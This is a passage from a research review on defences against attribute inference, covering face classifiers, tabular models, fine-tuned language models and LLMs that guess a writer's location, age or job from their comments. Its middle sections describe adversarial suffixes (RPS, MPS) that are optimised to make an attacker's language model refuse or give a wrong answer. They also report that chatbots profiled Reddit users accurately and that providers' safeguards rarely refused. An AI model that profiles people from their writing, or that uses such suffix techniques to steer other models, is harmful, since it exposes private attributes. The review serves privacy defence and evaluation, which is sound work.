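To test whether confidence was responsible, Zhang and colleagues divided a model's raw scores by a constant, the *temperature*, before converting them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the predicted name. Raising the temperature of a defended model from 4 to 35 lowered its confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. Making an undefended model more confident lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. An attacker who has the weights can rescale the scores in the same way, so these defences shouldn't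 be relied on once a model is public.

Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. An extended version of BiDO that trains on extra photographs of strangers lowered the model's average confidence on such photographs to 0.22 and kept almost all of its protection. TL-DMI and Trap-MID showed little overconfidence even without this change.

It is also harmful in itself, for example when a face classifier controls a door. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the people the classifier was trained to recognise, the undefended model accepted 19% of strangers and the NegLS model accepted 98%.

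Zhang and colleagues recommend MixUp as a simpler alternative because it needs no extra data or new loss term. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, it cut attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and the classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 94.6%. The classifier's confidence on people it was not trained on fell to 0.27. MixUp had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also seemed to avoid most of the trade-off with robustness. Against changes of 0.0005 per pixel, it lost 9 to 12 points of accuracy, while AT-AT lost at least 70.

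These results conflict with the retest, in which attack accuracy against MixUp on FaceScrub rose from 48.8% to 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues used both of their attacks with the default loss, so they might have missed the same weakness. But they also mixed the photographs much more strongly. At their setting of 2.5, about three quarters of the blends contain at least 25% of each photograph, compared with fewer than a third at the retest's setting of 0.4. Neither paper tested the changed attack against strong mixing, so MixUp at that strength is promising but unproven.

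### What carries over to tabular records

All of these experiments used images, and none of them measured attribute inference. As with RoLSS, there is no long search to disturb when the attacker can simply try each value of one missing field. The mechanisms suggest what would happen, but someone would have to test it:

- **NegLS** inflates confidence scores. If it did only that to a model with two possible outcomes, the order of the scores would stay the same and CSMIA would make the same guesses. LOMIA doesn't use the scores at all.
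- **Trap-MID** catches a search that wanders into a decoy. An attacker who starts from a real patient's record and changes one field would probably never meet one.
- **MIDRE** would correspond to blanking random fields during training. The model might then rely less on the gene, much as it would with a weight penalty, but it would still use the gene whenever the field was filled in.
- **MixUp** would blend pairs of records. If the dose rises in a straight line with the number of copies of a variant, the blended records lie on the same line, and the model learns the same relation.

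The link with robustness may even run the other way. Robustness to changes in the sensitive field protects the attribute, as in *Robust Privacy*.

The retesting method does carry over to attribute inference. A defender can rerun the attack with different thresholds and, if any part of the attack is trained, a different loss, and can run every version on the undefended model too. Scoring is simpler than for faces because the defender can compare each guess with the true value, without a second classifier to judge it.

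## Language models and attributes inferred from text

Much of what organisations and websites hold about people is free text, such as discharge letters and online comments. Language models create two privacy problems with such text. In the first, an organisation *fine-tunes* a language model (trains an existing model further) on its own records, and the resulting model reveals attributes of the people in them. In the second, an attacker gives any capable language model something a person has written and asks for the writer's age, home or job. The writer needn't appear in the model's training data. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies both as "attribute inference attacks", but they need different defences because in the second case the attacker chooses the model and the person at risk controls only the text.

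### Diagnoses from a model of health records

The closest equivalent to the earlier hospital experiments is a test by Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. Their model, EHRMamba2, works like a language model but continues a patient's history using medical codes instead of words. They prompted it with a patient's age alone or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, leaving out any code directly related to the sensitive diagnosis. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the generated continuations.

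| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from 50 codes | PPV of those flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 6% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

The flags covered only 2% to 11% of the patients with each diagnosis, but they were far more reliable than random picks. Without an imputation baseline, it's unclear how much the model added, since a doctor who read the same 50 codes might have guessed just as well.

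The researchers changed the age in the prompt to check whether the model had memorised particular patients or learned general patterns. In two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made the same prediction for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. Retraining the model without the patients' records, the method Jayaraman and Evans used, would be a more direct test. The researchers did not test any defences.

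### Embeddings

Many systems store text as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras and Aslanidis, 2025) reproduces an attack that rebuilds a sentence from its embedding. An embedding can therefore expose any attribute that the sentence mentions.

Tonekaboni and colleagues found no such leak in their health-record model. Classifiers trained on its embeddings predicted the sensitive diagnoses no better than chance (AUC around 0.5). But the continuations generated from the same 10 to 50 codes reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75, so the model had extracted some relevant information from those codes. Either the embeddings omit that information or the classifiers were too weak to find it.

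A common defence adds differentially private noise to text embeddings equally in every direction, which also damages meaning that doesn't need hiding. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes SPARSE, which concentrates the noise on the dimensions most sensitive to a concept the user wants to hide, such as a medical condition. Its likely weakness is that the less noisy dimensions may still contain proxies for that concept. A defender should check for this by training a new classifier to predict the concept from the noisy embeddings.

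### Names and cities from fine-tuned text models

Most tests of defences for fine-tuned language models measure whether the model repeats personal details, a narrower question than whether an attacker can infer an attribute. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports to write follow-up plans. Their attacker prompts the model with the text just before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter, and lets the model complete the name.

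Besides differential privacy, they tried two remedies after fine-tuning. *Unlearning* trains the model to give chosen names a lower probability. *Preference training* trains it to produce text with the personal details masked.

| Training | Names completed, small model | Names completed, large model | Task score (small, large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 | 83 | 0.52, 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 48 | 0.72, 0.74 |
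| Differential privacy | 27 | 50 | 0.70, 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 29 | 51 | 0.70, 0.64 |
| Preference training | 31 | 3 | 0.72, 0.70 |

(The models have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The small fine-tuned models' figures are averages over several runs, and the large models' come from one run each.)

The first row serves as an imputation baseline, because the hospital's reports are private and a model without fine-tuning presumably completes names by guessing from the context. Szep and colleagues describe the best reduction as only about 40%, but differential privacy cut the small model's excess over the baseline from 21 names to 2. This comparison is rough because the count for ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between runs. The large model had no excess over the baseline even with ordinary fine-tuning.

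After preference training, the large model completed far fewer names than the baseline, so it has probably learned to withhold names in general rather than forgetting them. A regularisation penalty aimed at personal details backfired in a single run on the small model, which completed 6,841 names, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning.

An attacker who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need it to write the detail out. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, look for a named person's city, birth date or email address in models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations. Their attack compares each candidate's probability after a prompt about the person with its probability after a general prompt. Here is an invented example:

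| Candidate | After "The city of Anna Weber is" | After "The city is" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Graz | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |

London is the more likely answer only because it is likely for anyone. Adding the name makes Graz 50 times as likely, so the attack ranks Graz first. Furukawa and Oprea found that even limited knowledge of the person's circumstances could substantially raise the attack's success. Defenders can use the same comparison to measure what fine-tuning added.

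Redacted copies of the training records can also help an attacker. In *R.R*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to repeat a masked training text with the gaps filled in, then use a reference model to help rank the candidates for each gap. A hospital that trains a model on full records and publishes masked copies would supply the prompts for this attack.

Fine-tuned models can also reveal facts about the whole dataset, such as how common a disease is among the patients in it, as Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* An attacker could use such a fact as the prior that the warfarin-style attack needs, although inferring it isn't itself attribute inference.

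### Guessing attributes from what someone wrote

The second problem needs no fine-tuned model. Suppose that someone posts this invented comment:

> My daughter got her Abitur results the same week they moved me to nights at the tram depot.

The Abitur is the German school-leaving exam, which people usually take at about 18. The writer therefore probably lives in a German city with trams, works in public transport and is between 40 and 60. The comment states none of this, so software that deletes names, places and ages would leave it unchanged. An attacker could get these inferences just by pasting the comment into a chatbot and asking about the writer.

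In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles that they had labelled by hand with attributes such as location, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. Using the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found little beyond common links and quotations, so the models were inferring the attributes rather than recalling them.

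Neither masking personal details in the text nor relying on model providers' safeguards worked well. After a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service masked places, ages, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking helped most where the text stated the attribute outright (accuracy fell from 85% to 44%) and least where people had found it hardest to infer (69% to 62%). Providers' safeguards rarely blocked requests, and even Google's models, which refused most often, refused only 10.7%.

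### Rewriting the text

If a language model can find the clues, it can also help to remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, proposed a loop:

1. One model acts as the attacker, guessing the writer's attributes and explaining which clues it used.
2. A second model rewrites those parts of the text, for example by changing "my husband" to "my partner".
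3. The loop repeats until the first model can't infer anything or a set number of rounds has passed.

On 426 Reddit profiles, five rounds of rewriting reduced GPT-4's accuracy as the attacker from 86.7% to 41.6%, compared with 66.3% after Azure's masking. Accuracy stayed about 10 points higher when the rewriting model did not receive the attacker's feedback. In a study, 50 participants found the rewritten texts much more readable than the masked ones.

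Precise facts were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46.1%. Some of the correct guesses that remained relied on stereotypes. The model could still guess that the writer of a comment about lipstick was a woman after the rewriting removed every mention of her sex. Staab and colleagues leave open whether that attribute counts as anonymised. Francis and Wagner would presumably say it does, because the guess relies on a general pattern.

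Using a commercial model for the rewriting means sending it the private text. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model that runs on the user's own machine. They rewarded it for rewrites that left an attacker unsure while preserving the meaning. A separate, stronger model then attacked the results and scored how much meaning survived:

| Rewriting method | Attack accuracy, ordinary comments | Attack accuracy, harder texts | Meaning kept, ordinary comments |
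|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 78% | 1.00 |
| Azure masking | 61% | 73% | 0.94 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 38% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 33% | 0.42 |

GRASP hid more than the commercial model did, but it also removed much of the text's meaning. Even its most private version barely protected income in the ordinary comments (56% down to 54%). All the texts were synthetic, and the training covered only eight attributes, which don't include health or political views.

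### Misleading the attacker's model

Another approach leaves the clues in place and tries to make the attacker's model answer wrongly. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, did this before modern language models existed. Their attacker infers the city someone lives in from their public ratings of mobile apps. AttriGuard runs on the user's side in two phases:

1. For every possible city, it finds the smallest change to the ratings that would make a classifier predict that city. It uses its own classifier, on the assumption that the attacker's will respond similarly.
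2. It picks a city at random and makes the corresponding change. It chooses the probabilities so that the attacker's answers come close to a target, such as uniform guessing, without changing too many ratings.

Changing at most four ratings per user on average reduced the accuracy of several attacks by 75%, including attacks adapted to the defence.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, apply a similar idea to text. They begin with TRACE, a version of the rewriting loop that also gets a list of the words to which a language model pays most attention when it infers the attribute. They then append a short string of tokens, the *suffix*, that makes the attacker's model decline to answer. The search for the suffix, called RPS, swaps tokens at random and keeps the changes that raise

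$$\log p(y_1=\text{“I”})+\beta\,\log p(y_2\in R\mid y_1=\text{“I”})$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first two tokens of the model's reply, $R$ contains words such as "cannot" and "apologize", and β weights the second token. A model that begins with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse. For models that answer anyway, a variant called MPS searches for a suffix that produces a specific wrong answer.

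These are the attack's success rates on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting:

| Attacker's model | No defence | Staab and colleagues' loop | TRACE | RPS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 26% | 24% | not tested |

TRACE improved little on the earlier loop here, although it did better with a weaker rewriting model and on a second dataset. On real Reddit comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%, while the loop reduced it to 41%. The percentages in that test are all multiples of one seventieth, so the test probably covered only about 70 labels.

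RPS appears far stronger partly because its near-zero figures count every refusal as a failure. If the attacker guesses at random after a refusal, the success rate is about 14%. The suffix is also easy to remove. When the attacker cut up to 64 characters off the end of the text, accuracy rose from 2% to 27% on Llama 2 but stayed below 1% on Llama 3.1. When GPT-4o first removed anything odd from the text, accuracy rose to 24% on Llama 2 and 34% on Llama 3.1.

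A more basic problem is that the search needs the target model's token probabilities, so the table has no RPS results for GPT-4o or Gemini. One suffix optimised for three Llama models kept accuracy below 7% on two others, so a suffix can transfer within a model family. But an attacker who gets a refusal can try a different model.

MPS cut the accuracy of one such model, Qwen2.5, from 58% to 10%. A wrong answer doesn't alert the attacker the way a refusal does. But if the attribute has only two values, an attacker who suspects the defence can take the other value. AttriGuard's random choice avoids this weakness.

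Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh found further evidence against relying on deception. In one version of GRASP, they penalised only the training attacker's correct guesses. The model learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them, and the stronger attacker recovered them. Its accuracy on the harder texts was 43%, against 38% for the full version. The disguised texts also kept more of their meaning, so lighter editing may explain part of the gap. Deleting clues is still safer than disguising them, because a comment stays online while attackers' models improve.

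### Which earlier defences carry over

Several defences applied during training work for a fine-tuned model, but they can't protect a writer from an attacker who uses someone else's model. *PATCH* (2025), which edits a model's inner workings to remove leaks, compares its method with others, including DP-SGD with ε between 1 and 8 and deleting all names, locations and mentions of race before fine-tuning. Deletion is the text version of leaving an attribute out, and the Reddit results suggest that it will often fail because the remaining text still contains proxies. Running the rewriting loop on the training records might remove more proxies, but none of these studies tried it.

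A defender who uses differential privacy must account for patients with several reports, as with repeated hospital stays. Freezing most of the model helped against face reconstruction but looks less promising here. Szep and colleagues froze all the original parameters and trained only a small set of added ones, and the small model still completed more names after fine-tuning. Withholding token probabilities blocks Furukawa and Oprea's attack in its current form, although an attacker could estimate the probabilities by repeating a query many times.

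A defender who has labels for the sensitive attribute could apply the information penalties, the fairness constraints or BCorr to a fine-tuned model that predicts a fixed outcome, but none of the language-model studies here tested them. k-anonymity needs records with fixed fields, and the limits on splits need a decision tree, so neither transfers to free text. The defences that disturb an image generator's search have no obvious counterpart for free text or tabular records.

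Organisations also fine-tune language models on tables, and attribute inference against these models could be compared directly with the earlier experiments. However, *Tab-MIA* (2025) tests them only for membership inference. Some attacks exceeded an AUC of 0.95 after minimal fine-tuning, but they were less successful when the tables were in wordier formats such as HTML or JSON. Yeom and colleagues built an attribute inference attack from a membership test, so a defender should assume that these models can leak attributes too, and run that attack on them before release.

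## Judging the evidence for a defence, and why there is so little

A defender choosing among these methods needs to know how hard anyone has tried to break each one. The table below includes only tests of attribute inference and excludes results on faces or on membership inference. An attack counts as adaptive only if someone changed its method to suit the defence, rather than just retraining it on the defended model. The last column covers tests by people who did not design the defence.

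| Defence | Datasets | Model types | Strongest attack | Adaptive? | Tested by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymous training data | 1 | 1 | One attack on a decision tree | No | No |
| Synthetic training data | 4 | 1 | Classifier trained on explanations | No | No |
| Leaving the attribute out | At least 5 | At least 1 | Classifier trained on outputs or explanations | No | No |
| Deleting exposed records | 2 | 1 | Neuron attack | No | No |
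| Balancing correlations (BCorr) | 2 | 1 | CSMIA, LOMIA | No | No |
| Ordinary regularisation | At least 2 | 1 | Yeom and colleagues' attacks | No | No |
| Information penalties | At least 3 | 3 | CSMIA, LOMIA | No | Yes |
| Censoring inner layers | 5 tasks | 1 | Classifier with a "de-censoring" step | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness constraints | At least 6 | At least 1 | Comparing the models before and after | Yes | Yes |
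| Differential privacy | At least 8 | 3 | Neuron attack | In one test | Yes |
| Limits on decision trees | 3 | 1 | Known outcome plus leaf counts | No | One rule, on the same data |
| Labels instead of scores | 2 | 2 | LOMIA | Yes | No |
| Smoothed predictions | 1 | 1 | Search over possible ages | No | No |
| Noise on explanations | 4 | 1 | Classifier trained on explanations | No | No |
| Defences built against face reconstruction | 0 | 0 | None | | |
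| Rewriting text | At least 3 | No model to protect | Commercial language models | In part | Yes |

The evidence for k-anonymity comes from a single experiment on one decision tree with one secret, and the evidence for smoothing comes from a single experiment on one insurance model with one secret. Synthetic training data, deletion, BCorr and noisy explanations were each tested in only one paper, on two to four datasets. The evidence for limits on decision trees is not much stronger, because the attacks targeted one attribute in each of three datasets and none were run on random forests or AdaBoost.

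A long record of tests doesn't make a defence good. Differential privacy has the longest, and much of it consists of attacks that still worked. Four of its eight datasets also say very little, because the private models had learned almost nothing. They come from *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, whose accuracy figures look different next to the score for always giving the more common answer:

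| Data | Always the commoner answer | Ordinary network | Private networks, ε from 0.01 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 75.9% | 84.6% | 73.7% to 76.1% |
| Credit | 77.9% | 75.1% | 37.9% to 69.3% |
| Reoffending | 63.5% | 75.8% | 63.3% to 65.7% |
| Hospital | 50.0% | 56.5% | 50.0% to 50.5% |

Whatever an attacker inferred from those private networks, the result can't tell a defender how much a useful private network would leak.

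Outside teams could repeat many of these tests with little effort. Jayaraman and Evans published their code, and the code for the explanation study is also public. Kabir and colleagues released their trained models too.

### Complaints of neglect

Researchers have said for years that the subject is neglected. In 2020, Goldsteen and colleagues wrote that most work on protecting training data concerned membership inference and that "far less attention has been dedicated to attribute inference". Jayaraman and Evans wrote in 2022 that attribute inference had received "scant attention from the research community", although they considered it the more direct privacy concern. In 2025, Kabir and colleagues described tabular data as "far less investigated for vulnerabilities" than images and other kinds of data. Researchers who propose a new attack or defence have a reason to stress the gap it fills,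 but these are three separate teams, and the table supports their claim.

Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have changed this only in part. For models trained on tabular data, this work added BCorr, noisy explanations and *Robust Privacy*, but so far the evidence for each comes from its designers. Evidence has grown faster in other areas. Two other teams have already compared their text-rewriting methods with Staab and colleagues' loop, and one retest of face classifiers covered 52 models.

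*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they run from data to model or from model to data. In the second group it lists model inversion, membership inference and training data extraction, but doesn't name attribute inference. None of the six earlier surveys that Wang and Luan compare with their own is devoted to attribute inference. These surveys are only part of the literature, so a wider search might find more on the topic.

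### Membership inference as the standard test

*A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020) reviewed more than 40 papers and found membership inference to be the most popular kind of attack. Its overview of defences also concentrates on membership inference, for which it describes differential privacy, several forms of regularisation and changes to the confidence scores. It classes attribute inference as a "reconstruction attack", and defences against those attacks get one paragraph, mainly about hiding the gradients that participants exchange while training a model together. Hiding gradients does not stop an attacker from querying the finished model with two versions of a gene to infer which one a person has.

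Membership inference is also easier to test. Researchers can use any dataset, because every record is either in the training data or not, and with equal numbers of each, a random guess is right half the time. To test attribute inference, they need a dataset with a sensitive field and have to compute the baseline. The survey's list of datasets fits this explanation. Of the 42 papers, 21 used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with no sensitive field. Seven used the Adult census data, and two used the warfarin data.

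A defence that works against membership inference may not help with other leaks, and can make them worse. Several papers recommend dropout against membership inference, but Rigaki and Garcia cite an experiment in which dropout strengthened *property inference*, where the attacker works out a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of women in it. Defences against property inference have also been neglected. In *Lessons Learned* (2023), Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues described their work as the first to focus on them, and contrasted this with the large literature on membership inference.

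### One name for two problems

Wu and colleagues warn that "model inversion" means something totally different in computer vision. This double meaning confuses readers, and it has also brought findings about images into discussions of attribute inference. To explain what causes reconstruction attacks, Rigaki and Garcia first cite Yeom and colleagues' work on overfitting and influence, which concerns attributes, and then a finding that models with more predictive power are easier to attack. That finding comes from networks trained on faces, chest X-rays and handwritten digits, whereas Mehnaz and colleagues' evidence from tabular data suggests that predictive power is not the root cause of attribute inference.

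The confusion between attribute inference and model inversion also makes the list of defences look longer than it is. Goldsteen and colleagues named two early investigations of attribute inference. One of them, MLPrivacyGuard, adds noise to the confidence scores to disrupt the kind of search used to rebuild faces, but attribute inference fills in one missing field and needs no such search.

### Weak attacks and missing baselines

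An attack can show whether a defence works only if it succeeds against the undefended model. Jayaraman and Evans found that the older attacks mostly did worse than imputation. Their own black-box attack also did poorly when used without imputation. Of the 100 patients it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic, 28% were, the same share as among all patients. On the census data, 5% of the 100 people it ranked as most likely to be Asian were, against about 6% of everyone. Running this attack on the patient data before and after adding a defence would probably give about 28% both times, whether or not the defence worked.

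Recent work still lacks baselines. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* considers whether its attack merely exploits ordinary correlations in the data. It rules this out because the correlation between each secret and the outcome is below 0.3, and the average correlation between each secret and the other fields is below 0.1. But one field can be very informative even when the average is low, and several weakly correlated fields can together predict the secret well. The researchers had auxiliary records that included the secret, so they could have trained an imputation model on them and compared its results with the attack's.

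### The belief that differential privacy had settled the matter

Some theoretical work suggested that attribute inference needed no separate defences. Yeom and colleagues had linked attribute inference to membership inference, and Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2021 that attribute inference fails whenever membership inference does. As Jayaraman and Evans summarise the resulting view, a differentially private model that resists membership inference is not vulnerable to attribute inference either.

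That view is correct for the attribute advantage but not for the gain over imputation. Not everyone held it, since Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues had already explained the limits of the guarantee. But anyone who did would have seen no point in designing and testing another defence.

### Secrets that the model needs

An owner can drop an attribute that the model doesn't need. That leaves the attributes the model relies on, and protecting those reduces accuracy.

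The unavoidable part of this loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a model answers only "high dose" or "not high", and that its answer must reveal nothing about whether the patient carries a gene variant. It then has to answer "high" equally often for carriers and non-carriers. Call that rate $r$, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of carriers and non-carriers who really need a high dose. The model's error rates in the two groups, $e_1$ and $e_0$, must satisfy

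$$e_1+e_0\;\ge\;|r-p_1|+|r-p_0|\;\ge\;|p_1-p_0|$$

If 60% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers need a high dose, the error rates for the two groups add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever the training method. Researchers have proved more general bounds of this kind. These bounds probably discourage work on defences, since anyone proposing a new method for the hard cases has to report a loss of accuracy, but this reason is harder to document than the others.

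### Too few usable records

Sensitive hospital data is rarely made public because people want to protect it. When Jayaraman and Evans began their experiments, they found only image datasets and "small-scale toy data sets". They could not use the existing Texas hospital dataset because its publishers had turned each record into 6,000 anonymised yes-or-no fields, so they built their own from the source files. They chose ethnicity and race as the secret attributes, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary stand-ins for more sensitive ones.

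Kabir and colleagues make a similar complaint about Adult and the General Social Survey. Both are barely large enough to train a reasonably accurate model, so they have too few records to vary the correlations and observe the effect. Missing answers make the problem worse. Goldsteen and colleagues discarded almost half of the General Social Survey records because the outcome was missing.

Researchers also haven't agreed on which datasets to use. The 42 papers in Rigaki and Garcia's table drew on 51 datasets, 26 of which appear in only one paper. Defences are very hard to rank when they are tested on different data and protect different secrets. The same survey found hardly any attacks on random forests or gradient-boosted trees, although both are widely used.

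### Whether the neglect matters

There is a reasonable case that changing the model would not prevent most attribute inference. If most of it is imputation, an attacker could do the same thing without the model. Jayaraman and Evans support this for attackers who can only query the model and already hold 5,000 representative records.

Their other results count against it. An attacker with 500 hospital records who multiplied the neuron score by the imputed probability reached a PPV of 62%. Imputation alone needed 5,000 records to do as well, so access to the model's internals made up for about 4,500 patient records. That estimate is very rough, because the 62% had a standard deviation of 8 points across runs. The neuron attack also did much better than imputation when the attacker's records were unrepresentative. With 500 records from the least populous census areas, the neuron attack reached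 85% and imputation reached 46%.

Kabir and colleagues provide weaker evidence that a model can reveal something that outside data can't. They used the model's confidence scores to rank states and districts by exposure, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one. An attacker who instead used a separate census sample as large as the training data, with every secret filled in, did no better than chance (−0.12). However, the researchers had set the correlation between marital status and income in each state themselves when they drew the training data, so an ordinary census sample couldn't have contained the pattern. A real hospital's patients may differ from public data in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

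The argument for neglecting defences holds when people can only query the model and good data is plentiful in the field, but not when the model is published and was trained on records that nobody else has. A defender needs the imputation baseline to tell which case applies, and most papers on defences leave it out.

### A minimum test

A test that would justify relying on a defence has to do at least the following:

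1. State the attacker: the secret value, the fields and outcomes the attacker knows, the access to the model, and the number and origin of the auxiliary records. Kabir and colleagues suggest a sensible rule, which is to assume a weak attacker when showing that an attack matters and a strong one when testing a defence.
2. Run imputation on the same people with the same known fields, and report the attack's gain over it with and without the defence. If the attack gains nothing on the undefended model, find a better attack before testing anything.
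3. Adapt the attack. Stock and colleagues adjusted a finished network until a classifier could no longer read a property of the training data from its parameters. The method worked against the specific classifier they had tuned it on but didn't protect against that kind of attack in general. The 2026 retests of face defences found similar failures after changing two settings. Ideally, someone who didn't design the defence should do this step.
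4. Report results by group as well as for everyone.
5. Measure how useful the defended model is, and compare it with always giving the commonest answer and with a model that simply leaves the attribute out.
6. Repeat the training and the attack, and decide beforehand how many runs to do.

### How many records a test needs

The number of runs in step 6 follows from the size of the effect that the defender wants to detect. Suppose that an attack flags 100 people and is right about 50 of them. The standard error of the PPV is

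$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

so the true value could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A defence that lowered it to 45% would probably go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of flagged people on each side (with and without the defence) has to be

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.45\times0.55)}{(0.50-0.45)^2}\approx1{,}560$$

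The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Larger effects need far fewer people:

| Fall in PPV | Flagged people needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 40% | about 385 |
| 50% to 30% | about 90 |

Jayaraman and Evans flagged 100 people in each of five runs, for a total of 500 with each defence and 500 without. If the runs were independent, they had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV of about 9 points. Their finding that deletion and differential privacy didn't help on the hospital data therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but they could have missed a benefit of 5 points. Detecting that with the same probability takes about 1,560 people on each side, or 16 runs at 100 people per run. Flagging more people in each run reduces the number of runs needed, but PPV usually falls as the list gets longer, so the lists with and without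 the defence need to be the same length.

Results by group require the most data, because each group needs its own 1,560 flagged people on each side. Testing ten groups also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 40%. Keeping that chance at 5% overall requires a stricter threshold for each group, which raises the number needed to about 2,650 per group on each side. Few hospitals have that many patients in a small minority. For such a group, the defender should report the smallest improvement that the test could have detected, so that readers don't take the lack of a detected difference as proof that there is none.
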